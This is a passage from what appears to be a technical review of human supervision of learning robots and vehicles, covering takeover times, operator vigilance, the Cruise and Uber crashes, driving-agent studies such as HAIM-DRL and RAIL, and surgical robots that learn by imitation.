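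*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots that were first trained with expert supervision and then improved from their own runs without further human corrections. Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent, measured in 120 trials on robots that had supplied no training data. However, a success rate from 120 trials gives little information about rare harm.

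### How long a takeover takes

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers of automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the warning or the critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. At 15 m/s, this adds 18 metres to the stopping distance calculated earlier with a delay of 1.5 seconds. Almost all the studies used simulators, and five used a real car.

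Average takeover times across the experimental groups ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long they chose to wait. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds on average. Takeover was 1.41 seconds faster with a sound or vibration warning than with a purely visual one, though few studies tested this.

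Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles. They cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, in which drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over, but warn that results from real cars and simulators can differ considerably. They also stress that takeover times are typically right-skewed, so a minority of drivers take much longer than the average.

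Suppose, for illustration, that individual takeover times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. One driver in 20 would then need more than 5.6 seconds, and one in 100 would need more than 7.9. With a warning seven seconds ahead, the most common choice in experiments, about one driver in 55 would not even begin to act in time.

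### Acting before understanding

A driver can brake without knowing what is happening around the car. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a three-lane road and then reproduced the positions of the vehicles. They needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this, and at least 20 seconds to judge the other cars' relative speeds. A driver who takes over after 2.7 seconds therefore probably acts before fully understanding the surrounding traffic. Under British guidelines, remote operators should match the awareness and response time of a safety driver in the car, although they see the road through a video link that adds a delay.

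*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined data from two simulator experiments and found that drivers' steering and speed took eight to ten seconds to stabilise after a takeover. It also cites an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to prevent a collision. A study that recorded only reaction time would have counted these responses as takeovers.

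A fast response may be a bad sign. Across 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This is a correlation, and drivers may have had less time in situations that were already more dangerous. The review also associates urgent warnings with slower takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found faster takeovers in urgent situations. They may define urgency differently, but designers can't rely on it to speed people up.

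### Attention and skill both fade

Participants in these experiments usually knew that they might have to take over, but a supervisor at work may wait weeks before needing to. The classic experiment on vigilance is in Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). People watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half-hour and about one in four after that. The task was far duller than watching traffic, but supervising a reliable robot in an empty corridor may be nearly as dull.

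When a car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to keep watching, drivers are also more likely to look away from the road and do other things than when they drive themselves. Vasta and Biondi (2025) found this in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, an analysis of 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Mental workload did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that supervising left drivers more rested. The evidence on the effect of time is mixed. Gruden and colleagues cite one study in which drivers' eyes responded more slowly after 20 minutes of automated driving than after five, although their takeovers were no worse.

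Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a program's judgement instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* with students who monitored gauges in a simulated flight task. Some had a program that alerted them to events, but it gave no alert for a few events that were visible on the gauges. Students with the program responded correctly to 59 per cent of these events, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. A supervisor who has come to expect alerts may likewise overlook a danger plainly visible on the screen.

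Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the difficult part. The operator loses skill through lack of practice, yet has to take over in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than usual. Her argument applies closely to a learning agent. As the agent improves, its supervisor gets less practice from routine takeovers, and the rare takeovers that remain are harder.

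### Counting the missed dangers

If a machine needs $p$ takeovers per hour and the supervisor misses a share $m$ of them, the rate of missed dangers is $p \times m$. With one needed takeover in 1,000 hours and 5 per cent missed, this is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 0.05 = \frac{1}{20{,}000},$$

or one missed danger in 20,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 machines that each run eight hours a day would have one every two and a half days. The next table shows what happens if the agent becomes ten times better but its supervisor becomes less attentive.

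| Needed takeovers | Share missed | Hours per missed danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 5% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 5% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 20% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 50% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 80% | 12,500 |

Suppose a supervisor misses 5 per cent of dangers, and a better agent needs help a tenth as often. If the supervisor becomes less attentive and misses 50 per cent, the better agent is no safer than the old one was, and at 80 per cent it is more dangerous. The share missed can grow at most twentyfold, from 5 to 100 per cent, so an agent that needs help less than a twentieth as often is safer however inattentive its supervisor becomes.

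In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested how rarity affects the share of targets people miss by having them look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in 100 did. The share missed rose about fourfold, but tools were 50 times rarer, so misses per image fell by a factor of about 12. If supervisors behaved like this, a better agent would still make the system safer, though by less than the drop in its takeover rate suggests.

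However, one danger in 1,000 hours is far rarer than one image in 100. Observing 100 real dangers at that rate would take 100,000 hours, and staging dangers to save time makes them more frequent. The 5 per cent in the calculation is therefore an assumption, as is any figure for how fast it grows.

With a supervisor on standby, a danger goes unanswered if the program misses it or the supervisor fails to handle the call. If the program misses 22 per cent of dangers and the supervisor fails to handle 5 per cent of calls, then $1 - 0.78 \times 0.95$, or about 26 per cent, of dangers go unanswered. If a danger arises once every 1,000 hours, one goes unanswered about every 3,900 hours. With a program that misses 2 per cent, as in the marble task, the interval would be about 14,500 hours.

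### What might keep a supervisor effective

Driver monitoring uses cameras and other sensors to check whether the supervisor is paying attention. It is worth trying because supervising drivers have been found to look away more. But in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) notes that looking at the road, understanding the scene and being able to control the car are different abilities that return at different rates. If the car asks the driver to look ahead, the glance may show only that the driver heard the request. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but its analysis did not determine whether they took over better. Monitoring is therefore better supported as a way to detect inattention than as a way to confirm that a driver is ready to take over.

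More direct evidence supports earlier warnings. In real-vehicle tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that two current cars issued takeover requests only about half a second before leaving the lane. The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed suggest giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* cites work in which warnings 10 to 60 seconds ahead led to safer takeovers.

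More warning time doesn't always help, though. Drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with more time took control an average of 1.35 seconds later. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the suggested warning times left an average of six seconds after the takeover. A buffer doesn't help if the program can't foresee the danger, such as a child running out from behind a van.

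The evidence for drills is limited to short-term practice. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, participants were a full second faster on their second takeover. Both takeovers happened in the same experiment, often in the same scenario, so the result does not show whether practice helps months later in an unfamiliar emergency. Bainbridge recommended regular hands-on control or simulator practice, but she also noted that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Staging dangers would also show an employer how many of them its supervisors miss.

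Limits on the number of machines per supervisor are based mostly on arithmetic. Yu and colleagues ran three towel-folding robots at once and collected more than twice as much human correction as with one robot in the same time. This is evidence of efficiency, but it doesn't establish a safe limit. If each robot needs help a fifth of the time, independently of the others, then when one of the three calls, the chance that at least one of the other two also needs help is $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36 per cent. If 100 machines each need two minutes of help once in 1,000 hours, only about one call in 300 coincides with another. The second figure depends on the machines failing independently, and a snowstorm or a faulty software update could make dozens of them call at once.

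If the supervisor does not respond, the system can stop automatically. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car that warns a sleeping driver, repeats the warning every five seconds and comes to a standstill after 30 seconds. The experiment used this design but did not test how safe such stops are. Gruden and colleagues mention two studies in which drivers could hardly regain stable control in some situations. The researchers recommended that the car stop by itself in those situations, without first prompting the driver to take over.

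This kind of stop still requires a safe place to stop, and a motorway lane is not one. It also does not help when the program fails to detect a danger, or when the supervisor responds in time but steers the wrong way.

### Why the agent also has to be tested alone

In Sirius, the human operator and the robot together completed every task with both the weak initial policy and the improved ones, so their joint success rate could not show whether the robot had learned anything. To find out, Liu and colleagues tested the policies without the operator, with 32 trials per method on the real arm.

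A supervised trip shows what the agent would have done alone only until the first takeover. Without the takeover, the agent might have corrected itself, or it might have crashed. If it had avoided a crash, it would still have had to deal with the results of its mistake, such as being stopped across two lanes. Because supervisors usually prevent such situations, supervised tests leave out many that an unsupervised agent would have to handle.

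A small share of human control does not replace a test of the agent working alone. If a human takes over for two seconds of a robot's three-minute run, the human has controlled about 1 per cent of it. But if those two seconds stopped the robot from dropping a glass, and the same thing happens on every run, the agent would never succeed alone. Lin and colleagues make their agent work unaided at intervals to measure its skill, but they do not count passing one of these stretches as completing the task.

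Testers can remove the supervisor where a failure can do no serious harm. On a public road they must keep the supervisor, but they can estimate an upper bound on the agent's risk by counting every takeover as a crash, as described earlier. Both tests need a fixed policy, so testers would have to freeze one version before testing a fleet that keeps receiving new policies, like the one Wang and colleagues trained.

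## Autonomous driving

To avoid danger, a driver or a driving program can brake to a halt, hold the lane, pull over or hand control to someone else, but each is a conservative action only under certain conditions. Braking is safe only if the traffic behind can stop too, and holding the lane is safe only if the lane ahead stays clear. Pulling over safely requires knowing what is beside and beneath the car, and a handover requires a person who is ready to drive. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car pulled over without detecting the pedestrian underneath it, and in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a test car relied on an operator who was looking at her phone. Both cars depended on backups like those needed by agents that learn from human takeovers, although the investigations don't describe either car as such an agent.

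### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

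| Time from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the car's lane. Braking now would avoid any contact. |
| −0.25 s | The program commands steering and braking. |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h. The program registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over. |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to the live video. The car is already moving. |
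| 5.8 s | A wheel slips against her legs, and the program begins a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres. |

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the program was designed to make the car either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was after a collision, depending on where the impact occurred, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side impact. When a person is under the car, any movement can injure her further, so the conservative action was to stay still. The backup failed because the program had the wrong description of the state, and the proof that a backup keeps a machine safe assumes that this description is right.

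The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition, but Koopman points out that the term only means a stable, stopped state and does not guarantee minimal risk. He argues that the car had enough information to treat a collision with a person as possible, and should have waited for a remote assistant's approval before moving again. Wheel slip ended the manoeuvre early, although the program still hadn't detected a trapped person. Without the slip, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

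Cruise changed the program so that the car would have remained stationary in this accident. It estimated that the same flaw could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a flaw is very hard to find in testing but matters in a large fleet. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), an account of the company's remote assistance, its driverless taxis cover over four million miles a week. At that mileage, the flaw would cause such a collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

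Staying put can also cause problems. Cruise's cars had already caused friction with the city by blocking roads and obstructing emergency crews, and a car stopped on a railway crossing would be in danger. No single stopping rule suits every collision, but waiting for a person to look is a reasonable default when the car may have hit someone and nothing is about to hit the car.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. By then, Cruise had ceased operating and none of its driving software was in use on public roads (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

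### A program and an operator that relied on each other

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

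The car was travelling at 71 km/h when its sensors detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The program classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The program determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the program did not alert her. By then, the program could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limit of 7 m/s². Its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.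 The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the program recognised the emergency. Constant braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, but the program also limited how quickly braking could increase, which would have removed most of that reduction. Ending the one-second pause before braking would therefore have helped much more if Uber had also relaxed this limit.

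The operator was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Drivers in the studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, usually after a warning. An attentive operator would therefore probably, but not certainly, have prevented the crash or reduced its force.

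The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Uber had removed other safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference, and five months before the crash it went from two operators per car to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and such routine makes close attention hard to sustain.

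In an emergency, the program in effect handed over to the operator without alerting her, and she had left the driving to the program. Uber later put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's own emergency braking active, phased out the one-second pause and let the program brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash.

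### Learning from takeovers on real and simulated roads

An agent that learns to drive needs a supervisor with much the same job as the Tempe operator. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) is an early example of this supervision in a simulator. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real vehicle in *From Learning to Mastery*. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026) presented a method called RAIL in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, and used simulation to study faults and attacks.

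| | *HAIM-DRL* | Real vehicle | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | One driver with seven years' experience | A driver with a wheel, pedals and an override button | The paper doesn't say |
| What counted as a failure | A collision | No failure count on real roads | A collision or leaving the lane or road |
| Human time | 65 minutes of supervision, with 7,759 of 30,000 steps under human control | 100,000 supervised steps, with no figure for human control | 30,000 training steps, with no figure for human time |
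| Final tests | Simulator, without a supervisor | Campus roads, with no statement about supervision | Simulator, with takeovers possible in the attack tests |

*HAIM-DRL* builds on Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) and adds a penalty for accelerating or braking hard enough to disturb the traffic behind. Without it, a cautious car can endanger the one behind by stopping abruptly. On one trip that the paper shows in detail, HACO's car stopped three times, while *HAIM-DRL*'s stopped once, to give way at a roundabout. In a simulator that limited the car to 40 km/h, the trained *HAIM-DRL* agent reached its destination on 85 per cent of test trips and averaged 0.76 collisions per trip.

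Li, Wang and colleagues worked on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. Their agent received 240 distance measurements, the car's speed and position in the lane, and the next 30 points of its route. It set the steering and acceleration ten times a second. The method, H-DSAC, is a version of proxy value propagation whose critic predicts a normal distribution of values with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single number. For a human action, training then pulls the mean towards the label of 1 with a strength proportional to

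$$\frac{1-Q}{\sigma^2}.$$

If the standard deviation doubles, the same error moves the mean a quarter as much. A label therefore has less effect on the mean where outcomes vary widely.

In the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. Takeovers then declined until about step 50,000, when the team introduced more complex traffic and takeovers rose sharply again. By step 80,000, the vehicle could complete the training route without help. Li, Wang and colleagues report that training took about two hours, although 100,000 steps at ten steps per second would take two hours and 47 minutes.

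The trained vehicle completed the training route in a test and drove on a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and handled a busy intersection. These conditions were much harder than the empty 250-metre road in Kendall's 2018 work. But the paper does not report how many test trips, takeovers or near misses occurred on real roads, and it includes no tests of other methods on the vehicle. The result shows that a person can train such an agent in real traffic in an afternoon, but it provides little evidence of how often the agent would fail.

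In simulator tests with three runs per method, H-DSAC had 0.31 collisions per trip, against 0.65 for proxy value propagation, with a similar amount of human driving. The success rates of 83 and 80 per cent were too close to show which method was better.

### Correcting the agent before the human has to

RAIL places an automatic layer between the agent and the human. At each step it calculates three danger signals between 0 and 1. They measure how far the car's path departs from the planned curve, how soon it would hit something, and how unusual the laser sensor's readings are. If $r_i$ is a signal and $w_i$ its weight, the risk score is

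$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{3}(1 - w_i r_i),$$

with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose the collision signal is 0.8 and the other two are 0.2. The score is then $1 - 0.94 \times 0.68 \times 0.94 \approx 0.40$. Above a threshold of 0.3, the program blends the agent's command with a correction, such as extra braking or a speed limit. The human can still override the result.

The formula is meant to let one strong signal raise the alarm by itself, but with these weights only the collision signal can. A steering fault alone scores at most 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold.

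In ordinary simulated traffic, RAIL performed almost the same as *HAIM-DRL*. Both reached the destination on 85 per cent of trips, with 0.75 and 0.76 safety violations per trip respectively. The figures for the earlier methods are identical to those in *HAIM-DRL*, which suggests that Wasif and colleagues reused them. This weakens the comparison, because the two studies gave their cars different sensors. In CARLA, a second simulator, RAIL succeeded on 41 per cent of trips after 8,000 training steps, against 38 per cent for *HAIM-DRL*, but it had slightly more violations (12.38 against 11.25).

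The benefit was larger under attack. In one test, an attacker added false steering or acceleration commands for five seconds out of every 30. In the other, the attacker made the laser sensor report an obstacle four metres ahead.

| Method | Attack | Successful trips | Attacked trips with a takeover | Attacked trips ending in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | False commands | 58% | 90% | 75% |
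| *HAIM-DRL* | False commands | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| RAIL | False commands | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| HACO | False obstacle | 74% | 24% | 29% |
| *HAIM-DRL* | False obstacle | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| RAIL | False obstacle | 80% | 3% | 11% |

For HACO under false commands, the shares of successful and crashed trips add up to 133 per cent, so they can't refer to the same set of trips. Even so, RAIL had both fewer takeovers and fewer crashes, which is better evidence than fewer takeovers alone. Crashing or leaving the road on a third of attacked trips is still a very high rate.

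Corrections can also make the car drive too cautiously. RAIL normally applies a small penalty for using them. Without this penalty, average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the success rate fell from 85 to 74 per cent, while violations barely changed.

Human corrections can also improve a car's progress more than its safety. *Learning from Human Driving* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used keyboard takeovers in CARLA to improve three existing driving programs by imitation, without reinforcement learning. On the longest routes, all three programs got further and their overall scores rose, but their scores for obeying traffic rules fell, from 0.72 to 0.65 for the best program.

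### How people supervise driverless services

In commercial services and their test fleets, human supervision takes three main forms. A safety driver in the car can steer and brake immediately. A remote assistant answers the car's requests for help while the driving software stays in control. A remote driver steers or brakes the car over a data link. Only safety drivers and remote drivers can take over control as humans do in the learning experiments.

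Waymo relies on remote assistants. In February 2026, it had about 70 on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying that the assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a response team in the United States, which deals with crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped car. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* reports that the team would do so at 2 mph. It adds that the assistants do not continuously watch live video and that the car can reject their advice.

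Some cars have no controls that would let a passenger drive, so the program can't hand over to one in an emergency. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July 2026, US regulators cleared Amazon-owned Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels. The approval covers up to 2,500 cars over two years, and Zoox also needs state and local permission. A proposal to allow driverless taxis without brake pedals was still pending then.

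Rules for the remote staff who assist autonomous cars have lagged. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff. His office argues that a car without a safety driver needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a person at the wheel. The investigation found that the companies set their own limits on communication delay, and he announced a bill to set standards for delay, staff qualifications and reporting.

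None of these accounts describes an agent that learns from takeovers through reinforcement learning. An assistant who tells a car which lane is open does not supply a steering angle or braking force, so a method such as proxy value propagation would have no human action to label. Companies may use records of such requests to improve their software, but the results from Tianjin and the simulators do not apply to these services, and the services' safety records do not support the learning methods.

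### Delay, authority and a place to stop

According to The Verge, Waymo puts the delay between a car and its remote assistants at about 0.15 seconds for US centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. If these are one-way times, a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 or 7.5 metres while an image reaches the assistant and a command returns. It travels another 41 metres if a remote driver takes 2.72 seconds to react. A faster link would therefore shorten the total delay only slightly. It would not have helped in San Francisco, where the car moved off 0.05 seconds after stopping, so a remote human can prevent that kind of mistake only if the car waits for them.

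The designer also has to decide whether the car follows the human or the program when they disagree. A car that can reject advice has some protection against a mistaken assistant. All seven companies told Senator Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office writes that an NTSB investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The incidents related to remote staff that TechYes (2026) lists include one in Austin, in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus that had its stop arm extended.

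When a car has stopped somewhere safe, a sensible rule is to let it move only if both the program and the human agree. This rule doesn't work for a moving car, because a remote assistant who stops it in a motorway lane may cause a collision. While the car is moving, the program needs to plan a stopping place in advance, and to slow down or choose another road where none is available. Passenger cars without controls need such plans most, because nobody on board can take over the driving.

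### What a takeover count measures

Developers count takeovers because they are easy to record, and the learning studies use the counts to show progress. But the count depends on the road and the supervisor as well as the agent. In Tianjin, takeovers jumped at step 50,000 because the traffic became harder. A company could lower its count by choosing easier roads. In Tempe, the only takeover in the final seconds came 0.02 seconds before impact, so a takeover log would have contained no sign of a problem until it was too late to prevent the crash.

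A high number of takeovers doesn't mean that the supervisor prevented many accidents. With HACO under false commands, 90 per cent of attacked trips included a takeover and 75 per cent ended in a crash or off the road, so in at least 65 per cent the human took over and the car still crashed or left the road.

If a program learns from the takeover count, these errors can affect its behaviour. RAIL chooses among its corrections partly by whether a takeover follows within a set time. If an inattentive supervisor overlooks a danger and does not take over, RAIL treats the correction as a success, which would train it to favour weak corrections.

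A driverless service may have no takeovers to count, and requests for assistance are a poor measure of safety. A car may request help at harmless roadworks but not before a serious mistake. Cruise's car, for example, made no request before it pulled over. Collisions and injuries per mile measure safety more directly, but such events are rare. Of 2,759 reports that NHTSA examined in the Cruise case, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, five involved a collision with one, and three of those collisions caused an injury.

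To show with 95 per cent confidence that a flaw causes fewer than one serious collision in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles on unchanged software without such a collision. Waymo's fleet covers that distance in under eight weeks. For a rate of one in 100 million miles, the lower end of Cruise's estimate, the same test would take Waymo's fleet nearly a year and a half.

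## Robots in healthcare

When a machine learns while acting on a patient's body, its safe set changes from person to person and from hour to hour. Patients differ far more than cars of the same model, which brake in much the same way, so that a company can learn about one from the mileage of the others. The same patient may also respond differently after exercise, during an infection or halfway through an operation.

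### One safe set for each patient

An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes is a simple example. Injected insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours, and the pump can't take it back. Let $G$ be the glucose level in mg/dL, $I$ the units of insulin still active and $k$ the drop that one unit causes. If the pump stops and the patient neither eats nor exercises, glucose settles at roughly $G - kI$. Doctors commonly treat a level below 70 as too low, so in this simplified model the pump can still prevent low glucose only if

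$$G - kI \ge 70.$$

Suppose two patients both have a glucose reading of 130 mg/dL and 1.5 units of active insulin. If each unit lowers the first patient's glucose by 20, it will settle at 100. If each unit lowers the second patient's glucose by 50, it will fall to 55 unless the patient eats or takes another drug. The second patient is therefore already outside the pump's safe set, even though their glucose is not yet low.

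The pump's sensor measures $G$, but $I$ and $k$ have to be estimated from past doses and readings, and both change. If exercise raises the first patient's $k$ from 20 to 45, the same reading leads to a level of 62.5. A designer could protect everyone by assuming the most sensitive patient, but less sensitive patients would then get too little insulin. At a glucose level of 300, a rule based on $k = 50$ allows 4.6 units, which would bring the patient with $k = 20$ down only to 208, above the usual upper limit of 180.

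Surgery and walking are both hard to model. During surgery, breathing moves tissue, each cut changes its shape, and a blood vessel may lie hidden beneath it. *Robotic Knee Tracking Control to Mimic the Intact Human Knee Profile* (2021) explains that people differ too much in body and nervous system for anyone to model one person's walking accurately. The wearer of an artificial leg also adapts to it, for example by changing their step length, so the agent's learning alters the system it controls.

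### Why doing nothing can cause harm

Switching off a robot that is in contact with a patient's body has consequences for the patient. The table gives examples of when a cautious response helps and when it harms.

| Machine | Response | Suitable when | Harmful when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Hold still | The gripper is closing off a bleeding vessel | The tissue moves while the gripper pulls on it |
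| Surgical robot | Release | The gripper is overstretching tissue | The gripper is closing off a bleeding vessel |
| Surgical robot | Withdraw | The jaws are empty and the way out is clear | The jaws still hold tissue |
| Powered leg | Support the knee | The leg is carrying the body's weight | The leg is swinging and has to bend |
| Insulin pump | Return to a known dose | Glucose is steady and within limits | Glucose is already low or falling fast |

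When a surgeon interrupts a surgical robot, holding still is often a reasonable first response because it gives the surgeon time to choose what to do next. *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026) describes a robot that a magnet steers through the ducts of the pancreas and liver. When the operator interrupts it, the robot goes into a safe hold. It can then resume after a check, switch to manual steering, or move the magnet out of the way.

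A powered knee needs a different response. A common controller makes the joint behave like a damped spring, with torque

$$\tau = K(\theta_e - \theta) - C\omega,$$

where $\theta$ is the knee angle, $\omega$ its speed, $\theta_e$ the angle at which the spring rests, $K$ the stiffness and $C$ the damping. With $K$ and $C$ at zero the knee goes limp, and a person standing on it may fall. With very high values the knee freezes, and the toe can catch on the ground as the leg swings forward. The safe response is to keep supporting the wearer with settings that suit the present part of the step. An exoskeleton, which moves a person's own limbs, might safely go slack on someone who can stand unaided but not on someone who is paralysed.

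Stopping an insulin pump prevents a further fall in glucose, which is right when glucose is low, but a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after many hours without insulin. If the learning program fails while glucose is steady, the pump should therefore return to the patient's usual background dose, and a separate rule should stop delivery when glucose falls too low.

### Surgical robots that learn by imitation

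During gallbladder removal, the surgeon clips and cuts two tubes, one of which carries bile. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a two-armed robot to perform this step by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders in the test. The organs were outside the animals' bodies, so there was no breathing or real bleeding.

The system has two levels. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the study, the upper level uses recent camera images to identify the next of 17 steps every three seconds. It also determines whether the robot needs a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The lower level turns the chosen instruction into about two seconds of movement.

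Humans contributed corrections mainly during training. The *SRT-H* project page describes how people deliberately put the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and demonstrated how to recover. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset from the same kind of procedure, contains over 18,000 demonstrations from 34 pig gallbladders, including such recoveries. In the final test, the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. People still loaded clips and changed tools, and the robot was about 41 per cent slower than an expert surgeon.

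A human can also correct the robot by voice, with instructions such as "move the left arm a bit to the left" (Periop Leader, 2025). This is easier than taking over two robot arms, but the lower level still determines how far "a bit" is. A spoken correction therefore can't replace a direct takeover when the lower level is at fault.

At 95 per cent confidence, eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent. Long procedures are demanding because each step is another chance to fail. If each of 17 steps succeeded 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 16 per cent of procedures would include at least one failure.

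Work has since moved to living animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. A policy trained to imitate these demonstrations then operated on four other rabbits, controlling two robot arms and the electric current that cuts tissue. The surgeon specified the current phase of the operation for the policy and could take back control at any moment.

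The policy completed three of the four operations, in 15 to 34 seconds each. In the fourth, the surgeon handed over one arm in a position from which it could not move well. An automatic limit stopped the arm before the policy acted, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. The failure shows that control can be lost during the handover, even when both the surgeon and the policy are competent.

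A human takeover would have been too slow to prevent many possible injuries. The robot's speed limit was 50 mm/s, so an instrument could travel 75 mm inside the rabbit during a 1.5-second human delay. Yee and colleagues therefore also relied on automatic limits. Electric current could flow only if the policy requested it strongly enough and twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's safety switch allowed it. Another limit stopped the robot if an instrument strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point in the abdominal wall. When the policy was in control, no instrument strayed more than 0.84 mm, and every breach of the limit that day occurred while a human was steering the robot.

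Their simulator tests also show that accurate copying is a poor measure of safety. As the team let more of the image network change during training, the error in predicting the surgeon's movements fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of simulated runs that put too much strain on the entry point rose from 6 to 69 per cent.

### Where reinforcement learning has reached in surgery

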